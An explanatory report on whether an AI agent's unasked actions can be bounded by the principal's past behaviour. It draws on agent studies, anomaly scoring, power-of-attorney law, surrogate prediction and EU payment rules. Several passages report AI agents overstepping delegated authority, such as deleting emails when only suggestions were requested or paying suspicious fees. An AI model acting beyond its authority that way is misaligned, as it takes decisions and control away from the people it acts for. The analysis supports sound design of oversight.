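# Using a Principal's Own Past Behavior to Bound What an Agent May Do Unasked

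## The proposal and the terms needed to judge it

An agent acts for someone else, the principal. Lawyers and company buyers are agents, and so are AI systems that pay bills, send email, delete files or book travel for a person. The principal gives the agent limited power to act, called delegated authority. This authority rarely covers every case in advance, so the agent often faces actions that the principal neither ordered nor ruled out, and must either go ahead or ask. If it goes ahead without asking, the action is called an unasked action.

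An unasked action can be wrong even if it does no damage. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an assistant which emails she could delete and finds that it has already deleted some. The deleted emails were only promotions, but she had asked for suggestions. Agents overstepped their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 test runs. The rate was 14.0% in runs where the agent consulted the principal before finishing and 21.6% in the others. This is a correlation, though it remained after adjusting for the model and the type of task.

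Asking also burdens the user. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* points out that a designer can make even a very capable agent consult its user before every step. In the simulated bookings of *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026), such an agent can succeed at every task, but only by interrupting the user several times in each.

One proposal is to settle the choice using a record of what the principal normally does. The agent goes ahead with familiar actions and asks permission for unfamiliar ones. Comparing conduct with a person's own past is a much older idea than AI assistants. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, quotes a 1980 report in which James P. Anderson suggested catching intruders on someone else's computer account by looking for use at odd hours and for abnormal frequency, volume or patterns of access. The proposal applies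 the same comparison to an agent that the principal has deliberately given access.

### Four actions and three uses of history

Suppose an assistant pays bills, shops and sends email for one person, and holds twelve months of that person's records. Four actions come up in the same week:

- The usual grocery order, for €60.
- €900 to a plumber for an emergency boiler repair. The boiler has never failed before, and the person would certainly want it fixed.
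- €60 to a payee the person has never paid.
- An email sending the month's bank statements to the accountant, as on the first of every month. A thief took over the accountant's mailbox last week.

An agent can apply the principal's past conduct to these actions in different ways. With *history as a limit*, the agent may do only what the principal has done before. With *history as a trigger*, the agent must ask before taking an action that departs from the baseline, which is a statistical summary of what the principal normally does. For other actions, it follows its other rules. With *history as consent*, if the principal has done or approved something before, that counts as permission for the agent to do it.

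| Action | Limit | Trigger | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| €60 groceries | Inside the limit; other rules decide | No question; other rules decide | Goes ahead |
| €900 boiler repair | Barred | Ask | No permission from the record |
| €60 to a new payee | Barred | Ask, if the baseline covers payees | No permission, unless "paying €60" is the thing done before |
| Statements to the hijacked mailbox | Inside the limit; other rules decide | No question; other rules decide | Goes ahead |

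The grocery example shows how treating history as consent differs from treating it as a limit or a trigger. If the person has told the assistant to ask before spending more than €50, the assistant still asks when history is only a limit or a trigger. When history counts as consent, a year of grocery orders can override that instruction. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) takes the opposite position for customer-service agents, with each confirmation covering one exact action, once, and any change needing a new approval.

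In the boiler case, a trigger lets the person settle the matter with one reply, but under a strict limit that reply isn't enough. While the house stays cold, the person must either pay the plumber directly or widen the assistant's authority before it can pay.

Whether paying the new payee matches the principal's past behavior depends on how one describes the act, because the amount is familiar but the recipient is not. Agents do confuse approval of an amount with approval of a recipient. In *ScamWorld* (2026), a test of web agents against online fraud, some agents voiced suspicion but paid anyway, treating the user's spending limit as approval of unexpected fees or private payees.

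None of the three uses stops the email to the accountant. Consent is slightly worse than the others because the assistant's maker can also excuse the harmful email by citing the twelve earlier ones as authorization.

### Whose record is it?

"Past behavior" can mean what the principal did, what the principal approved, or what the agent did. Bank statements and sent mail from before the assistant arrived show what the principal did. They are the most direct evidence of the principal's habits, but someone who habitually does a task may not want a machine to do it.

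People approve so many requests that even a log of approvals is an unreliable guide to what they want to permit. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic says that most prompts probably concern safe commands, but also that review can become habitual. In Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 people outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to approve every action still let through 40% of the overreach. In another group, which had set standing rules beforehand, 17 of the 23 people whom the assistant asked let it read their private messages. A system that learned from those answers would treat reading private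 messages as permitted. Approvals also depend on the agent's recent performance. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that people were much less willing to grant permissions after an agent had made a mistake.

Records of the agent's own conduct can reveal a malfunction or a hijacking, but they cannot establish that the principal wanted what the agent did. For example, an agent that has overpaid the same supplier every month for half a year is behaving consistently. *TraceAegis* (2025) builds a baseline from an agent's past runs and checks whether each new step has appeared before under the same conditions. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes a score from 0 to 100 based on an agent's last 50 actions, with consistency making up a fifth of the weight.

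In practice, the records of the principal's actions and the assistant's also get mixed. Once the assistant takes over the groceries, the bank statement lists its purchases alongside the principal's. After a year, a twelve-month window may contain little besides the assistant's purchases, so the assistant would be using its own behavior as the baseline for the principal's. To avoid this, every entry needs a label showing who acted and who approved.

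### How a baseline produces a question

Building a baseline starts with features, the measurable properties of an action. For payments, *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity* (2026) uses amount, timing, frequency, merchant and customer history, and adds the agent's identity and delegated spending limits.

The builder then chooses an observation window, the stretch of past time that the baseline covers. In the example, a twelve-month window contains one annual insurance premium and no boiler repair. A longer window captures more rare events but also more abandoned habits, because people's conduct genuinely changes over time (habit drift). *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a test of phone assistants, includes a traveler who had mostly booked window seats but had recently switched to the aisle. Agents matched the user's preferences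 less well on tasks of this kind than on average.

The proposal also needs a measure of distance from normal. For a single number, the simplest is the z-score, z = (x − μ) / σ, where x is the new value, μ is the average of past values, and σ is their standard deviation, a measure of spread. If grocery orders average €58 with a standard deviation of €8, a €60 order has a z-score of 0.25. If payments to tradespeople average €120 with a standard deviation of €60, the €900 repair has a z-score of 13.

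Scoring several features together takes more care because they vary together. A big grocery order, for example, is less odd just before a holiday. *Should I Raise The Red Flag?* (2019), a survey of anomaly scoring, describes the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for this using the features' variances and covariances. Another method in the survey measures the new action's distance from its nearest neighbors among past actions. This suits household spending rather well because rent, groceries and phone bills form separate clusters, and their average resembles none of them.

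The method of combining scores can determine whether the agent asks before paying a new payee. Suppose the amount scores 0.2, the hour 0.5, the weekday 0.3 and the unknown payee 4. The average is 1.25 and the maximum is 4. With a threshold of 3, a system that averages the scores pays without asking, while one that takes the maximum asks first.

The threshold usually comes from a rule of thumb. *Hybrid Efficient Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Early Pandemic Case Identification* (2024) sets it 2.5 to 3 standard deviations above the average score, while *Comparison of Outlier Detection Algorithms on String Data* (2026) sets it at a multiple of the average, such as double. Neither rule depends on how serious a mistake would be. A system can also have more than one threshold. The coding agent that Shukla, Feng, Wang and colleagues present in *Hedwig* (2026) takes some actions silently, takes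 others and reports them, and stops to ask about the rest.

When a person has few records, the usual remedy is to borrow data from similar people. One simple formula estimates the person's average as (n·a + k·m) / (n + k), where a is the average of the person's own n past actions, m is the group's average, and k is the number of personal records that the group's average counts as. If the person has no boiler repairs on file, n is zero and the estimate comes entirely from other households, for whom €900 may be ordinary. The assistant might then pay the plumber at once. That would be convenient, but the justification would be other people's behavior rather than the person's own.

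All these scores measure rarity, so the harmless boiler repair scores as more unusual than the routine but ruinous email to the accountant. Software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also cared about other things, such as whether they could undo an action and work out afterwards what had happened. A baseline includes neither unless its builder adds them.

### Why most questions would concern nothing wrong

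A detector's hit rate is the share of wrong actions it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of legitimate actions it flags. Suppose agents take 100,000 actions, of which 100 are wrong, and a baseline used as a detector has a hit rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 5%. It flags 70 of the wrong actions and 4,995 of the 99,900 legitimate ones. Of the resulting 5,065 questions, 70, or about 1.4%, concern a real problem.

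At this rate, an assistant that takes 20 actions a day would ask about 370 questions a year, or roughly one a day. About five of those questions would concern wrong actions, and about two more wrong actions would go ahead without a question.

Raising the hit rate hardly helps, because even if the baseline flagged all 100 wrong actions, the share of useful questions would rise only to 2%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise it to 12%. Axelsson made this point about detecting computer intrusions in the journal version of *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The paper's example is a site that logs a million records a day, 20 of which belong to intrusions. With a 70% hit rate, only 58% of alarms would be real even if the false alarm rate were 1 in 100,000. Based on studies of operators in power stations and mills, Axelsson expected most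 people to stop trusting an alarm by the time half of its warnings were false. The anomaly detectors in Axelsson's review had false alarm rates at least ten times too high.

The harm to the proposal depends on how often agents err, which nobody knows for household assistants. Zhang and colleagues measured an overall rate of 19.2%. If that share of actions were wrong, 77% of the same detector's questions would be warranted. But their tasks put agents under pressure to overstep, and they counted whole tasks rather than single actions, so the rate per action in ordinary use is probably far lower.

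Flagging a wrong action does not stop it either, because the person still has to refuse it. If people refused as often as Yan's participants did when they had to approve every action, they would stop about 42 of the 70 flagged actions.

### The case for trying it anyway

The detector above still looks good compared with asking about everything. It removes about 95% of the questions and still asks the person about 70% of the wrong actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how people tire of an agent that asks before every command and stop paying close attention to what they approve. Fewer questions might get better answers, though this hasn't been established.

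A personal baseline also accounts for differences between users. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, give the example of a uniform rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognized airlines. The rule is too strict for a customer of a specialist travel service and too permissive for someone who never wants to share their passport details.

Finally, the proposal doesn't require anyone to write rules, which people don't seem to do well. Yan had 35 participants set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later. When asked, they approved two thirds of the overreaching actions.

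Few studies have tested the proposal directly on AI agents. Of the 21 permission systems Michael and Roesner reviewed, one predicts permissions from a person's earlier permission choices, and two others turn a single decision into a lasting policy that the user cannot undo. Shukla and colleagues tested their agent on 11 file operations with invented developers.

In the closest experiment, Ning and colleagues gave seven models a log of 3,051 past events from one fictional person and 130 vaguely worded tasks. Some of the missing details were in the log, and the agent could get others only by asking. The best agent obtained 44% of the details it needed to ask for. More history led agents to ask fewer questions but did not improve their judgment about when to ask. One model, Qwen3.8-27B, asked for 34% of those details with no history and 21% with the full log. In its reasoning, it often considered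 asking but then settled on a guess based on past behavior.

In that experiment, the models filled in the details of a requested task and read the log themselves, with no separate baseline or threshold to stop them. The result is still a reason to be cautious about letting an agent read the record and judge for itself what counts as familiar.

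## Powers of attorney: what human agents may do on the strength of past conduct

Powers of attorney have the clearest rules on how far a person's habits entitle a human agent to act. A power of attorney is a document in which a principal authorizes someone else to act for them, often so that a relative can manage their money if the principal becomes unable to. The relative may know the principal's habits well but be unable to ask about a particular payment. Gifts are a hard case because they use up the principal's money, and the relative may be one of the recipients.

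### Gifts in the United States

The Uniform Power of Attorney Act of 2006 is a model law that US states can adopt and amend. Under section 201, an agent can make gifts only if the power of attorney expressly allows it. A general grant of authority to do everything the principal could do is not enough, because gifts can disrupt the principal's finances and plans for inheritance.

Even an express power to make gifts has default limits. Section 217 caps gifts to each recipient in a year at the federal gift tax exclusion, which is $19,000 in 2026, or twice that if the principal's spouse agrees to share the gift. Within the cap, the agent must follow the principal's objectives if the agent actually knows them. Otherwise the agent must work out what is in the principal's best interest. Utah's version lists factors to consider, including the principal's property, foreseeable needs, taxes, eligibility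 for benefits and personal history of making gifts.

A record of generosity can therefore support a particular gift, but it can't supply a missing power to give.

### Gifts in England and Wales

Section 12 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* gives every attorney (the English word for the agent) a small power to make gifts, without any special wording in the document. The attorney may give to the donor's relatives and connections, including the attorney, on "customary occasions", and to charities that the donor supported or could have been expected to support. In both cases the value must not be unreasonable given all the circumstances, especially the size of the donor's estate.

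The donor can use the document to narrow the attorney's power to make gifts but not to widen it, as the law firm Wrigleys explains in *New guidance on gifting from the Office of the Public Guardian*. According to the official notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, the gifts must be modest and the attorney can act only in the donor's best interests. A court can authorize larger gifts.

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* defines a customary occasion as a birth, marriage or civil partnership, an anniversary of one, or another occasion when families or friends customarily give presents. The standard is what people in general do, not the donor's own customs. The Act refers to the donor's own record only in the rule on charities, and even there an attorney can choose a charity that the donor never supported, if the donor might have been expected to support it.

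Wrigleys also notes that a donor who can still decide about a gift should make the decision. So English attorneys rely on the donor's habits when the donor can no longer decide, whereas the proposal for AI agents uses the principal's habits to avoid having to ask.

### A €200 birthday present

Suppose a father gave his son and daughter €200 each every year on their birthdays for twenty years. The father can no longer make decisions about money, and his daughter holds his power of attorney. She considers three gifts.

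| Gift | US model law | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|
| €200 to her brother on his birthday | Only if the document grants a power to make gifts | Yes, if reasonable for the father's estate |
| €2,000 to her brother on his birthday | Needs the same power; below the cap, but history gives little support | Depends on the estate; she may need a court's approval |
| €200 to herself on her birthday | Needs the same power; as his daughter, she needs no further permission | Same test as for her brother |

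All three gifts must also fit the father's objectives or interests. If he now needs the money for his care, twenty years of gifts won't justify another.

A baseline built from past gifts would treat the €2,000 gift differently from the law. Every past gift was exactly €200, so the standard deviation is zero and the z-score is undefined. A system that replaced the zero with some small number would treat even €210 as highly abnormal. The legal test is the gift's size relative to the father's means and needs, so €2,000 could be modest if he were very rich and even €200 could be too much if he were poor.

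The daughter's gift to herself matches the record exactly, but in the US its legality also depends on her relationship to the principal. A neighbor acting as attorney who had also received €200 every year could not rely on that record, because under section 201 an agent who is not the principal's ancestor, spouse or descendant can't use the power to benefit themselves unless the document allows it. States can vary these rules, and the default gift power in the *Alabama Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2024) expressly includes the agent among the possible recipients.

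### When past conduct does create authority

Most agents have no power of attorney. They work from instructions, and the general law of agency determines what those instructions allow. US courts often consult a summary of that law, the Restatement (Third) of Agency. According to section 2.01 in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has actual authority to act if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes that the principal wants the action taken, and that belief accords with what the principal has conveyed to the agent by words or conduct. A good guess about what the principal would like does not give the agent actual authority if it is based on nothing the principal conveyed.

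Section 2.02 extends this authority to acts that are necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them. In an example from Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a teaching text, someone hired to drive a package across the country can buy gasoline on the principal's behalf but can't sell the principal's house. The text also describes a case in which a tax and estate planning attorney signed an arbitration agreement that came with a hospital admission form. The court held that the attorney had no authority to sign it.

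These rules depend on the purpose of the job, not on how often the principal has done something. An assistant told to keep the house in working order could reasonably treat the €900 boiler repair as part of the job, even though the record contains no such repair, but an assistant told only to order groceries could not. The Restatement defines an agent as a person, so the rules apply to AI systems only by analogy. They still fit the boiler case better than a strict historical limit does.

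A principal who acquiesces in a series of an agent's acts indicates that the agent may perform similar acts in future, according to the summary of the Arkansas Supreme Court's decision in *Central Surety & Insurance Corporation v. O. & S. Wholesale Company, Inc* (1937). If the assistant has paid the window cleaner every month and the person has seen each payment without objecting, the assistant has good grounds to pay again.

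Implied agency is the closest the law comes to treating history as consent, and the courts have kept it narrow. In *Brientnall v. Peters*, a Pennsylvania court found the evidence insufficient because the earlier acts must be repeated often enough, and close enough in time, to support the inference. Silence counts as consent only in some circumstances. In *Panamerican Operating, Inc. v. Maud Smith Estate*, which concerned what outsiders could believe about an agent's authority, a Texas court quoted the Restatement's test of whether a reasonable person would have objected. Someone who never noticed a payment had no occasion to object to it. The US Supreme Court's opinion in *Bronson v. Chappell* confines implied agency to cases where the law doesn't require written evidence of the appointment. An agent who needs an express power to make gifts therefore can't get it from years of unchallenged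 giving.

Approving one act afterwards is a separate matter. Under the Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction from a US federal appeals court, a principal takes responsibility for an unauthorized act by consciously approving it with full knowledge of the relevant events. Many of the quick approvals people give coding agents would carry little weight by that standard.

All of this concerns the agent's conduct and the principal's reaction to it. The proposal instead relies mostly on the principal's own conduct, and a person who buys groceries is not normally telling anyone else to buy them. Once the person has said "order the groceries", past orders help show which groceries they meant.

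Authority can also end while the habit continues. Under section 3.09 of the Restatement, it ends when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. If the assistant learns that a thief controls the accountant's mailbox, the twelve earlier emails no longer authorize it to send another. But it still has authority to send the statements if it has no way of knowing about the thief, even though the thief will receive them.

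### How well do people predict each other's choices?

Even as evidence of what someone wants, past behavior is only as useful as the predictions an agent can draw from it. The best-studied example comes from medicine. When patients can't decide about treatment and have left no instructions, US doctors usually turn to a surrogate, often a close relative, who must try to choose what the patient would have chosen.

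Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarize their 2006 review of 16 studies. In these studies, patients said what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations, such as a coma after a stroke, and surrogates separately predicted their answers. Across 2,595 pairs and 151 scenarios, surrogates predicted correctly about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than next of kin assigned by law. A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024), found a median agreement of 71% and a range of 33% to 100%.

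It is unclear whether discussing a person's wishes beforehand helps surrogates predict them. Shalowitz and colleagues found no improvement, and *I Wish I Knew* (2025) reports that later research on couples also suggests none. But the dementia review includes a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which earlier discussion was associated with considerably better predictions. Surrogates' own preferences may be part of the problem. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* (2020) found that people meant to follow their partner's wishes but could not entirely put their own aside.

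Shalowitz and colleagues then tried a crude rule that used no personal information. It predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of regaining the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. In the scenarios where a comparison was possible, which were probably easier than the rest, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. Knowing the patient personally gave the surrogates no measurable advantage over the rule.

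High agreement can also be misleading when nearly everyone wants the same thing. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a study of hypothetical strokes, surrogates predicted whether patients would want a clot-dissolving drug and were right 96% of the time. But 97.5% of the patients wanted it, so always answering "yes" would have been more accurate. Researchers correct for this with kappa, κ = (p − c) / (1 − c), where p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. Here p is 0.960 and c is 0.951, so kappa is only 0.18, compared with 1 for perfect agreement.

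An assistant's developer could make the same mistake by reporting that the assistant predicts 96% of a person's payments. If nearly all of those payments are rent and groceries, the figure is little evidence of how well the assistant predicts the payments where the person's answer is in doubt.

### Predicting patients from their own records

In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) propose further training a language model on one patient's emails, medical records, social media posts and perhaps purchases. A surrogate could then use the model to predict what the patient would choose.

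The proposal is to train a model on the patient's own words. It responds to criticism of an earlier idea, a predictor based on surveys of similar people. Critics argued that respecting patients means basing decisions on the patients' own reasons, not on what others of their age and background want. The new model is meant to come closer to this.

Some objections apply to the personal version too. The philosopher Mainz points out that people can care about how others infer their wishes, as well as the result. Someone might accept a prediction based on medical records but not one based on social media posts. Earp and colleagues reply that use should be voluntary wherever possible and that patients could choose the sources. That is a sensible answer, but it means the patient must permit the prediction itself.

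Other critics doubted that language models were reliable enough. Two of them, Starke and Jox, noted that models contradict themselves and respond to small changes in wording. They later helped to build a prototype with somewhat different methods. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues report in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) that its average accuracy was up to 70.6%, about the same as typical estimates for human surrogates. Nobody can fully validate such a system, because the patients whose wishes matter can no longer confirm them, so researchers have to test it on hypothetical questions put to people who can still answer.

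Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that if a patient's records contain clear evidence of their wishes, the family can read it directly, along with its date and context, which training a model on the records strips away. Without such evidence, the model will still produce a plausible answer, drawn from patterns in other people's writing. Marchegiani would prefer software that finds the relevant passages and shows them word for word.

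The dilemma leaves out cases where many weak clues together provide useful evidence, even though none of them settles the matter. But when the principal can still answer, it seems better to design an assistant to show its evidence than to say only that the principal would probably approve. The principal can then check a specific claim, such as "You used this plumber in March 2024 and complained about the bill."

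### Digital twins and people's own consistency

Researchers have tested similar predictions more widely with "digital twins", language models that imitate a particular person using information about them. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions about their personality, abilities, finances and choices. A few weeks later, the participants answered 88 of the questions again. Their second answers matched their first with an average accuracy of 81.72%, with partial credit for near misses on numerical scales.

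People do not fully reproduce their own answers even over a few weeks, so a perfect record of what someone chose last month would still mispredict some of this month's choices. Twins in the same project scored about 72%, which is 88% of the score people achieved in predicting themselves.

That result looks less impressive when compared with simpler methods. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. This time the twins had to predict answers to questions often quite unlike those in the record.

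| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The accuracy gap between the full record and the 14 demographic facts was not statistically significant. The full record had a clearer advantage in correlation, which measures how well the twins captured differences between people. But its correlation of 0.197 is still weak, and corresponds to about 4% of the variation in people's answers.

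Because the questions are new, this test is harder and more informative than one based on famous experiments, which may have been in a model's training data. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), which uses the earlier twin data, did not check for overlap with training data and warns against treating its results as a test of entirely new questions.

Survey answers differ from payments, and a household assistant could handle the monthly rent more easily than a twin can answer an unfamiliar moral question. But almost any method would work for routine actions. The assistant needs good predictions in new situations, where the twins' detailed records added little.

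### Why a correct prediction is not yet permission

Suppose the daughter knows for certain that her father would happily give her brother €2,000. Under the US model law, she still can't make the gift if the document doesn't give her the power to make gifts. This can seem perverse, since it blocks what he would have wanted.

One reason for the rule is that the person judging the evidence may profit from the conclusion. Another is that outsiders need something they can check. A bank can read a power of attorney, but it can't assess a daughter's or a computer's estimate of her father's wishes. A third is that people may want to make a decision themselves, however predictable it is. Someone who would approve every request to share their medical records may still want to be asked each time. Software that predicts which permissions a user would grant has the same problem.

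A principal's habits also don't always reflect what the principal wants. The New Hampshire General Court's *564-E:217 Gifts* lists evidence of the principal's intent separately from the principal's history of giving. The father may have kept giving the €200 presents out of duty and looked forward to stopping.

Evidence and permission overlap somewhat, because an agent's actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants. A principal can also grant a power and let past conduct determine its scope. Under section 213 of the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, an agent with authority over family maintenance can support the people whom the principal "has customarily supported" and continue the principal's contributions to a church or club, without a separate power to make gifts. Telling an AI assistant to "keep paying the people I normally pay" would work in much the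 same way. That instruction would cover the person's usual landlord but not the new payee.

A prediction can also become a grant of authority if the person adopts it while still able to decide. Earp and colleagues discuss Ballantyne and Style's suggestion that a predictor could draft a patient's advance directive, the document that records treatment wishes for later. The patient would then correct and approve the draft.

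## European payment rules: when a bank may skip asking the payer

Banks in the European Union already follow rules that resemble the proposal. When someone pays electronically, their bank must normally check that the order comes from them. It may skip this check if the payment fits the customer's usual behavior closely enough and meets other conditions. The bank has to decide by computer while the customer waits at the checkout, whereas a court can take months to decide what a person's habits implied.

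The check is legally called strong customer authentication. The customer proves their identity with two elements, normally of different kinds: something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone), or a physical trait (such as a fingerprint). For an online payment, the bank must also tie the check to a specific amount and payee, so that a code approving €180 to a shoe shop cannot be used to send €1,800 to somebody else.

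A bank that skips authentication still has a payment order and only assumes that the customer gave it, whereas an assistant that acts unasked has no order for that action. European practice is therefore directly relevant to whether past behavior helps identify a person, but only indirectly relevant to whether it can replace that person's decision.

### Article 18, step by step

The exemption is in Article 18 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018). It applies to remote payments, such as online purchases, only when the bank's own fraud rate is low enough, the amount is under a cap that depends on that rate, and a real-time analysis has found none of six warning signs.

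The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2017) matches the caps to the fraud rates:

| Payment of up to | Highest fraud rate allowed, cards | Highest fraud rate allowed, bank transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

A card payment of €180 is over €100, so the €250 row applies, and the bank's fraud rate for remote card payments must be 0.06% or lower. A bank at 0.05% may go on to look for the warning signs, but a bank at 0.08% can't use the exemption, however ordinary the purchase. It could still consider the exemption for a €90 card order from the same customer. If the customer paid the €180 by bank transfer, the limit would be 0.01%. The exemption is never available above €500.

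The fraud rate covers all of the bank's customers, not just the one paying. The regulation's chapter *Exemptions from strong customer authentication* requires the bank to divide the value of its fraudulent remote payments by the value of all its remote payments of the same type over a rolling quarter. Fraudulent payments count even if the bank later recovers the money. A bank with €200 million of remote card payments in a quarter can have up to €120,000 of fraud and stay within the limit for a €180 payment.

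This formula pools the payments that the bank authenticated with those it exempted, which can hide bad decisions about which payments to exempt. Suppose the bank authenticated €160 million of those payments, of which €20,000 was fraudulent, and exempted the other €40 million, of which €80,000 was fraudulent. Its overall fraud rate would be 0.05%, which is low enough, but the rate for exempted payments would be 0.2%, sixteen times the rate for authenticated ones.

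Even so, making an assistant's freedom depend on its results seems worth copying. An assistant's maker could measure how often unasked actions turned out wrong, and lower the spending cap when the rate rose. The maker should count unasked actions separately, for the reason just given. Finding the mistakes is harder, because people tend to notice missing money but may never notice that an assistant deleted an email or chose a worse insurance policy.

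### Six warning signs and one score

The remaining condition concerns the payment itself. The bank's analysis must not have identified any of the following:

- abnormal spending or behavior by the payer
- unusual information about the payer's device or software
- malware in the session in which the payer authenticates
- a known fraud scenario
- an abnormal location of the payer
- a high-risk location of the payee

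Some of these signs depend on the customer's own past, most obviously abnormal spending. Others can catch fraud that looks routine for that customer, such as a payment of the usual size from an infected computer. A household assistant would need something like the second kind to have any chance of stopping the email to the accountant's hijacked mailbox.

The bank must also give each payment a risk score that combines several factors, including the customer's previous spending patterns, the payment history of each of the bank's customers, and any departure from that customer's own history. If the bank supplied the device or software, it must also consider where the payer and payee are.

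Article 18 doesn't define "abnormal" or set how far back a bank must look or what score is too high, so each bank decides for itself. If a bank is too lax, its fraud rate should rise and it may lose the use of the higher caps. Article 18 doesn't penalize excessive caution, because the exemption is optional. A bank may authenticate every payment, though that would annoy its customers.

A company that checks for warning signs may still miss them because it has too little information. Companies in the payment chain see different information, so a trade association of payment companies asked the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU's banking regulator, whether a best effort was enough. The EBA answered in *Application of Transaction Risk Analysis (TRA) exemption* that a company must check for all six signs "as far as it possibly can" and should consider asking other companies in the chain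 for the information it lacks. In a separate answer, the EBA confirmed that only the company that wants to use the exemption needs a low enough fraud rate.

Some small payments are exempt without any behavioral test. According to the European Banking Authority, a remote payment qualifies if it is no more than €30 and the customer's previous payments of this kind total no more than €100. For contactless payments, the limits are €50 and €150. The limit on the running total matters for AI agents because they can make dozens of small purchases, each of them normal, before anyone checks.

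Article 18 gives different results for the household's week than a baseline alone would. A bank with a card fraud rate of 0.13% or lower could let the €60 grocery order through without asking the customer. The €900 boiler repair is over the highest cap, so the exemption wouldn't cover it even if the customer paid a plumber €900 every month. The €60 payment to a new payee is less clear, because a new payee isn't one of the six signs and the bank has to decide whether paying one counts as abnormal spending for this customer.

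In the proposal's terms, this is history as a trigger, but a familiar payment must also pass two controls unrelated to the payer's habits before the bank may skip asking.

### Why the fraud figures don't settle whether asking works

The European Banking Authority's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025), which summarizes a study with the European Central Bank, puts payment fraud in the European Economic Area at €4.2 billion in 2024, up from €3.5 billion in 2023. The rate was stable at around 0.002% of the value of all transactions, or €1 in every €50,000. This rate covers all types of payment, so it can't be compared with the 0.06% limit for remote card payments.

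The two institutions concluded that strong customer authentication still works against the types of fraud it was designed for, especially with cards. But they found that fraudsters increasingly manipulate the payer. Authentication is a poor defense against this because the real customer enters the code.

Comparing fraud rates between authenticated payments and the rest doesn't reliably measure the value of asking the payer, because banks don't choose at random which payments to authenticate. *The joint EBA ECB 2025 payment fraud report*, a summary by the software vendor Silent Eight, reports that the study found authentication lowers fraud overall but also observed higher fraud rates among authenticated transactions. Both findings can be true because of how banks select payments to authenticate.

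Suppose a bank handles 100,000 payments. It scores 80,000 as low risk, of which eight are fraudulent, and 20,000 as risky, of which 100 are fraudulent. The bank authenticates only the risky payments, which stops 80 of the 100 frauds. The fraud rate is then 0.1% among the authenticated payments, ten times the 0.01% rate among the others, even though authentication stopped most of the fraud in the risky group.

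To measure the effect of asking, a bank would have to authenticate a random sample of low-risk payments and compare them with the low-risk payments it left alone. An AI assistant's logs have the same weakness as a bank's ordinary payment records. If the assistant asks mainly about doubtful actions, those actions may go wrong more often than the others even when asking helps.

### What the new Payment Services Regulation would change

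The EU is close to replacing the law behind these rules. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position on a new Payment Services Regulation on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to none (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). The European Parliament's economic committee approved the text on 1 December. It will not be law until the final vote, which *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (The Portugal Brief, 2026) dates to 14 December. The regulation's measures would start to apply 18 to 21 months after publication (Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, *Ue*), so banks will use the present rules until at least 2028.

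The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which contains the compromise text from April, leaves the future of Article 18 partly open. The EBA would design new exemptions based on one or more of four criteria: the level of fraud risk, the amount or recurrence of the payment, the payment channel, and whether the payer is a consumer. Behavioral analysis could help assess fraud risk. A bank would keep the right to authenticate the payer even when an exemption applied.

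Under Article 83's monitoring rules, the payer's bank would have to analyze every payment before carrying it out, and the payee's bank would have to do so before releasing the money. Both would base the analysis on previous payments and on how people access their accounts online. If the payer's bank couldn't show that both banks had monitored a payment, it would have to refund the payer.

The same article limits the data that the payer's bank may use:

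- characteristics of the payer's behavior and surroundings that are typical of their normal use of the account's security credentials
- the account's payment history
- details of the payment, such as amount, currency, time and payee
- the range of internet addresses and the devices from which the payer acts
- information about the payee, and information from fraud-sharing arrangements with other banks

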